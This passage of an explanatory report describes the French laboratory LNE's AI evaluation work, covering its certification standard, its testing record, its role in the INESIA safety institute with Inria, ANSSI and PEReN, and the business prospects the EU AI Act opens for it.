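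ActuIA reported that the first certificate went to Axionable. Axionable had helped write the standard, so its certificate is weak evidence of demand from outside the working group. The other clients LNE presents are the DataLab of the bank Crédit Agricole and the road builder Colas. The DataLab's managers accurately speak of a certified project method. The Colas manager says that certifying "notre solution Infracare" (our Infracare solution) reassured potential customers. If customers take this to mean that LNE has tested how well Infracare works, they are inferring more than the standard supports.

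### The department and its 1,500 evaluations

The AI team had become a department by 2021, when ActuIA introduced Avrin as its head. He still led it in 2022 and was also coordinating METRICS, a European consortium of 17 robot testing centres, according to the speaker notes for the OECD's *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*. Delaborde had succeeded him by early 2024. The Académie des technologies (2024) lists her as head of the department, and de Mercey and Pillet give her the same title a year later.

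Avrin also gave ActuIA a reason for the 2008 start that does not appear on LNE's web pages. He said the work began on guidance from the public authorities, because of sovereignty concerns. He did not mention Quaero, but his account is consistent with it.

The department had about 15 engineers and PhDs in 2021, as well as doctoral students and trainees, and Avrin expected the number to double eventually. LNE's strategy to 2030 leaves limited room for this, because it allows the whole laboratory to grow by only 5%, or about 30 people, and other activities need staff too. Some of the department's staff worked on the speech campaigns. Olivier Galibert, who wrote up ETAPE with his colleagues, helps teach a one-day course on evaluating AI that LNE created in 2020 (LNE's *Intelligence artificielle* gives the programme).

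The department's place within LNE is not entirely clear, but it seems to belong to the testing side. Stéphane Jourdain, who speaks for the AI work in interviews, runs the division for environmental and medical tests. De Mercey and Pillet also list AI under research "hors métrologie française" (outside French metrology), next to 3D printing, nuclear power and food, so for budget purposes LNE's "AI metrology" is not part of the national metrology programme.

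In February 2025 LNE said it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics. In 2021 Avrin had reported more than 950 since 2008, so the pace seems to have risen from about 75 a year to about 140.

LNE does not define an evaluation in either place. If each system in each campaign counts as one evaluation, the total can rise quickly, since a single Quaero test drew 91 sets of results. A week of work on a robot at Trappes might also count as one. The figure shows long experience, but readers can't treat it as a count of customers or contracts.

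## LNE in France's AI safety institute and under the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

On 23 May 2024, LNE announced its framework agreement with the computer science institute Inria. Until then, LNE had mostly tested software built for a single task, such as transcribing a broadcast or steering a robot. The agreement extended this work to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, which can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract.

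### The agreement with Inria

The partners planned an "AI Evaluation" programme, run through a centre for research, experiments and checks. LNE's *AI* (2024) lists three aims:

- to study security risks and develop methods, protocols and metrics for evaluating general-purpose models;
- to develop new tests and offer test facilities to companies and public bodies, giving priority to systems that the AI Act covers;
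- to hold a recurring international evaluation campaign for general-purpose models, on both generic and specific tasks.

The campaign was closest to what LNE had done since Quaero, but general-purpose models complicate it. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and one that comes first at summarising contracts may come fourth at arithmetic, so the choice of tasks can decide the ranking. Developers also train these models on large parts of the web, where old test questions often end up, so they may unintentionally train a model on the answers. New questions for each campaign would solve that problem, but the organisers could then compare results across years only by rerunning the old systems, as in Quaero, and developers may no longer offer the old models.

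LNE also wrote that the campaign would "certify the performance" of general-purpose models. De Mercey and Pillet mention only recurring campaigns in their summary of the agreement, which is easier to defend. A campaign can show that one model answers more questions correctly than another, but certification needs a requirement to check against. For example, there is no agreed number of medical questions that a general-purpose model has to get right.

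### INESIA: four members and two supervisors

Eight months later, on 31 January 2025, the partnership became part of a larger one when the government launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. INESIA joins LNE and Inria with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's centre of digital expertise.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire anybody, sign a contract or own a server. When it tests a model, one or more of its members must do the work. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari say that INESIA's launch created no new entity but would let the members work together on a common strategy.

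Two government bodies steer INESIA. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which includes ANSSI, coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The directorate for enterprise (DGE), in the economy ministry, also oversees LNE. De Mercey and Pillet list three subjects for INESIA: systemic risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models. LNE's list has "securing advanced models" in place of the risks to national security.

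Neither list assigns subjects to particular members, but the members' other work suggests how they might divide them. Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about income tax. LNE could write several hundred tax questions with reference answers and measure how often the chatbot gets them right. ANSSI could look for ways an attacker might make it reveal taxpayers' data. Inria might study why it answers the same question differently on different days, and PEReN could help a regulator check whether the chatbot complies with the law.

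LNE's role is hardest to separate from ANSSI's, because a wrong answer from an AI system may be a simple error or the result of an attack. ANSSI also does plenty of AI work. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported in August that the agency was in heavy demand to assess products containing AI. It had issued a call for tenders for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, so its method was still unsettled a year and a half after INESIA's launch. The government's draft list of AI Act authorities also assigned the shared technical support to ANSSI and PEReN. LNE's clearest task in INESIA is therefore to measure performance and reliability.

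INESIA is also France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025, LNE counted ten institutes in the network, including those of the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya. LNE belongs to the network only through INESIA.

### Comparing language models across languages

LNE began its work for INESIA in 2024, before the institute was created, by contributing to a project that compared how well large language models perform in different languages. De Mercey and Pillet describe the project's purpose but give no results. LNE already had experience with multilingual testing, having helped run Quaero's speech tests in nine languages.

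Evaluators can compare a model's performance across languages by asking it the same questions in each, but translation can spoil the comparison. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in French and 70 in Swahili. The model may be worse at Swahili, but the translator may also have made some questions ambiguous, or the program that marks the answers may be less accurate in Swahili.

An evaluator could ask Swahili speakers to check the questions. If they find six bad translations, all among the questions the model got right in French and wrong in Swahili, the evaluator can drop those six from both tests. The model then scores 74 out of 94 (79%) in French and 70 out of 94 (74%) in Swahili, so translation errors caused more than half of the original ten-point gap.

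### A slow start

In early 2025 LNE was still waiting for the SGDSN and the DGE to give INESIA a roadmap. The government planned to fund INESIA from existing France 2030 programmes, in particular a €36 million "grand challenge" on AI evaluation. De Mercey and Pillet reported in September 2025 that nobody had yet used any of that money.

The €36 million fund is small compared with the rest of French spending on AI. The government's dossier *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) puts the money for new centres of research excellence at €360 million, and a 2026 report by the Sénat puts the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion. But €36 million would be a large sum for LNE, whose AI research brought in just over €1 million in 2024.

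In September 2026, Inria announced a research programme on the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a CNRS information service, gives its budget as €13.5 million under France 2030. The programme has the same name as the one LNE and Inria planned in 2024, so it probably carries out at least part of their agreement.

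LNE's share in it is less certain. The notice names only Inria, which runs the programme as France's "programme agency" for digital research. Such agencies organise research across a whole field, including at other institutions, so LNE could well take part. Even a tenth of the budget would exceed LNE's 2024 income from AI research, although such programmes normally spread their spending over several years.

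INESIA published its first output on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in creating AI models and seeking influence in AI safety instead. Expertise in testing could give it some influence, since a country can test models it did not build. But developers replace their models several times a year, so 22 months is a long time, and scores for models that few people still use have little value to regulators or buyers.

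### What the AI Act could bring LNE

LNE hopes the European Union's AI Act will create demand from companies. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are part of products that already need an outside safety check, such as certain machines and medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that the system meets requirements including those on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

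For nearly all the sensitive purposes, the Act lets providers assess their own systems, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications can write its own file and declare that the software complies. In two main cases, the provider instead needs a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity.

One is biometrics, which includes face recognition. LNE has tested face and voice recognition since REPERE. A provider of biometric software may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that translate the Act's requirements into detailed specifications. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. When the software is for the police or the immigration services, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

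LNE is therefore helping to write standards that could let some potential customers do without its services. De Mercey and Pillet report that its new contract with the state lowers the target for work on standards committees to 7,000 hours a year, but LNE is staying on the AI committee. Staying is still sensible, because an assessor has little to assess against without agreed standards, and a laboratory that helped write a test method is well placed to sell the test.

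The other opening is in regulated products, where LNE's group already works through GMED, a wholly owned subsidiary that certifies medical devices. GMED has the highest sales and the fastest growth of all the group's subsidiaries. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the body that assesses software for marking possible tumours on a scan as a medical device also checks it against the AI requirements. Much of the group's assessment work under the Act could therefore go to GMED, with LNE's AI department supplying tests.

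De Mercey and Pillet do not report that LNE has been designated a notified body under the Act. They describe its broader ambition to help developers, integrators and users validate and certify their AI systems. But the Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence, so if LNE were designated, it could not coach a start-up through the requirements and then judge whether the start-up had met them.

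LNE's 2025 to 2029 contract with the state extends its ethics committee's remit to impartiality. The inspectors also want the committee attached to the board, because it does not really report to the board now. The committee's reporting line would matter more if LNE became a notified body.

LNE needs no designation to offer testing and general advice. A provider that assesses its own system still needs evidence that the system is accurate and robust, and an independent test from LNE would be more credible than the provider's own figures. This may be the larger market, but such testing is voluntary, and a small company may prefer to save money by testing its own product.

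LNE has even less of a guaranteed role with general-purpose models, the subject of the agreement with Inria. The European Commission itself supervises the providers of these models. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could give LNE or its partners some work, but the Act does not reserve a role for national laboratories.

Companies also have more time than LNE expected when it built its platforms. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that the Commission postponed the rules for sensitive areas such as policing, justice and biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027. For regulated products such as industrial machines, the new date is August 2028. The Commission accepted the providers' argument that the technical standards were late. Jourdain had pointed to the same gap in 2024.

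CeSIA objects more strongly to another part of the Commission's plan, which would let providers decide that their own systems are not high-risk without recording the decision in the EU's public database. In CeSIA's view, this makes providers judges in their own case. The 2024 text already let them make that decision but required them to register it. Without registration, regulators would find it harder to spot doubtful exemptions, and companies would have less reason to pay for tests that might justify an exemption.

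The delay gives LNE time to develop tests and apply for designation, but it also postpones sales, because a customer whose deadline has moved by sixteen months can leave testing out of this year's budget.

### Research income up, sales down

The inspectors titled their chapter on AI "le LNE à la croisée des chemins" (LNE at the crossroads). They found lively research in the field. In 2024, 19 study contracts on AI brought in €1.153 million, an average of about €61,000 each. The total was €120,000 (nearly 12%) more than in 2023, and about a sixth of the €6.8 million that LNE earned from study contracts for its public missions.

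LNE spent an average of about €78,000 per employee on payroll that year. At that rate, the AI contracts would have paid for about 15 people, roughly the number of engineers and PhDs in the department in 2021, with nothing left for equipment. The breathalyser contract with the interior ministry brings in nearly twice as much as all of LNE's AI research.

LNE's commercial AI work slowed in 2024 because public contracts ended and LNE could not replace them. The inspectors do not say how much income it lost. LNE's total commercial sales grew by 6% that year, so the slowdown was specific to AI.

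LNE admitted to the inspectors that the expected commercial business had not materialised, and said that demand in AI comes more from public authorities. This explains why few of its customers are companies, but not why sales slowed, since the contracts that ended were also public. Most likely, the state still wants LNE's AI expertise but pays for it more through research funding than by buying services. If so, the "commercial" side of LNE's AI work also depended heavily on public money.

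De Mercey and Pillet add that changes brought by the AI Act have left companies uncertain, especially small and medium-sized ones. The postponement has probably prolonged that uncertainty. French public regulation of AI is also "particulièrement complexe" (particularly complex), according to the Sénat's report. Messina and colleagues had blamed the slow growth of commercial demand in the Quaero years on immature technology. That explanation is weaker now that companies sell AI products widely, and uncertainty about what the law will require is more convincing.

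When the inspectors visited, LNE was reviewing its AI strategy and planned to keep looking for customers for Immersion. It works with French Tech Paris Saclay, a network of start-ups, to explain AI regulation, testing and certification to young companies. It also approaches chambers of commerce and start-up associations with help from Systematic, a technology cluster. In 2022 LNE considered its own support scheme for start-ups, but dropped it because it lacked money and available experts.

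These efforts may bring in customers once the deadlines are closer, but LNE's management model limits how long it can wait. Each operating unit is accountable for its results at full cost, and commercial activities are not supposed to lose money. LNE has already stopped testing toys and childcare products for the market surveillance authorities because the work had begun to lose money and the authorities rarely requested it.

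LNE's AI work is better protected than its work on toys was, because LNE counts much of the AI work as research and can finance it through state and European programmes. None of the inspectors' seven recommendations concerns AI, and LNE still treats AI evaluation as a growth area. Its strategy to 2030 assigns most of its few additional posts to the operating departments and lists AI evaluation among the activities that will need them.
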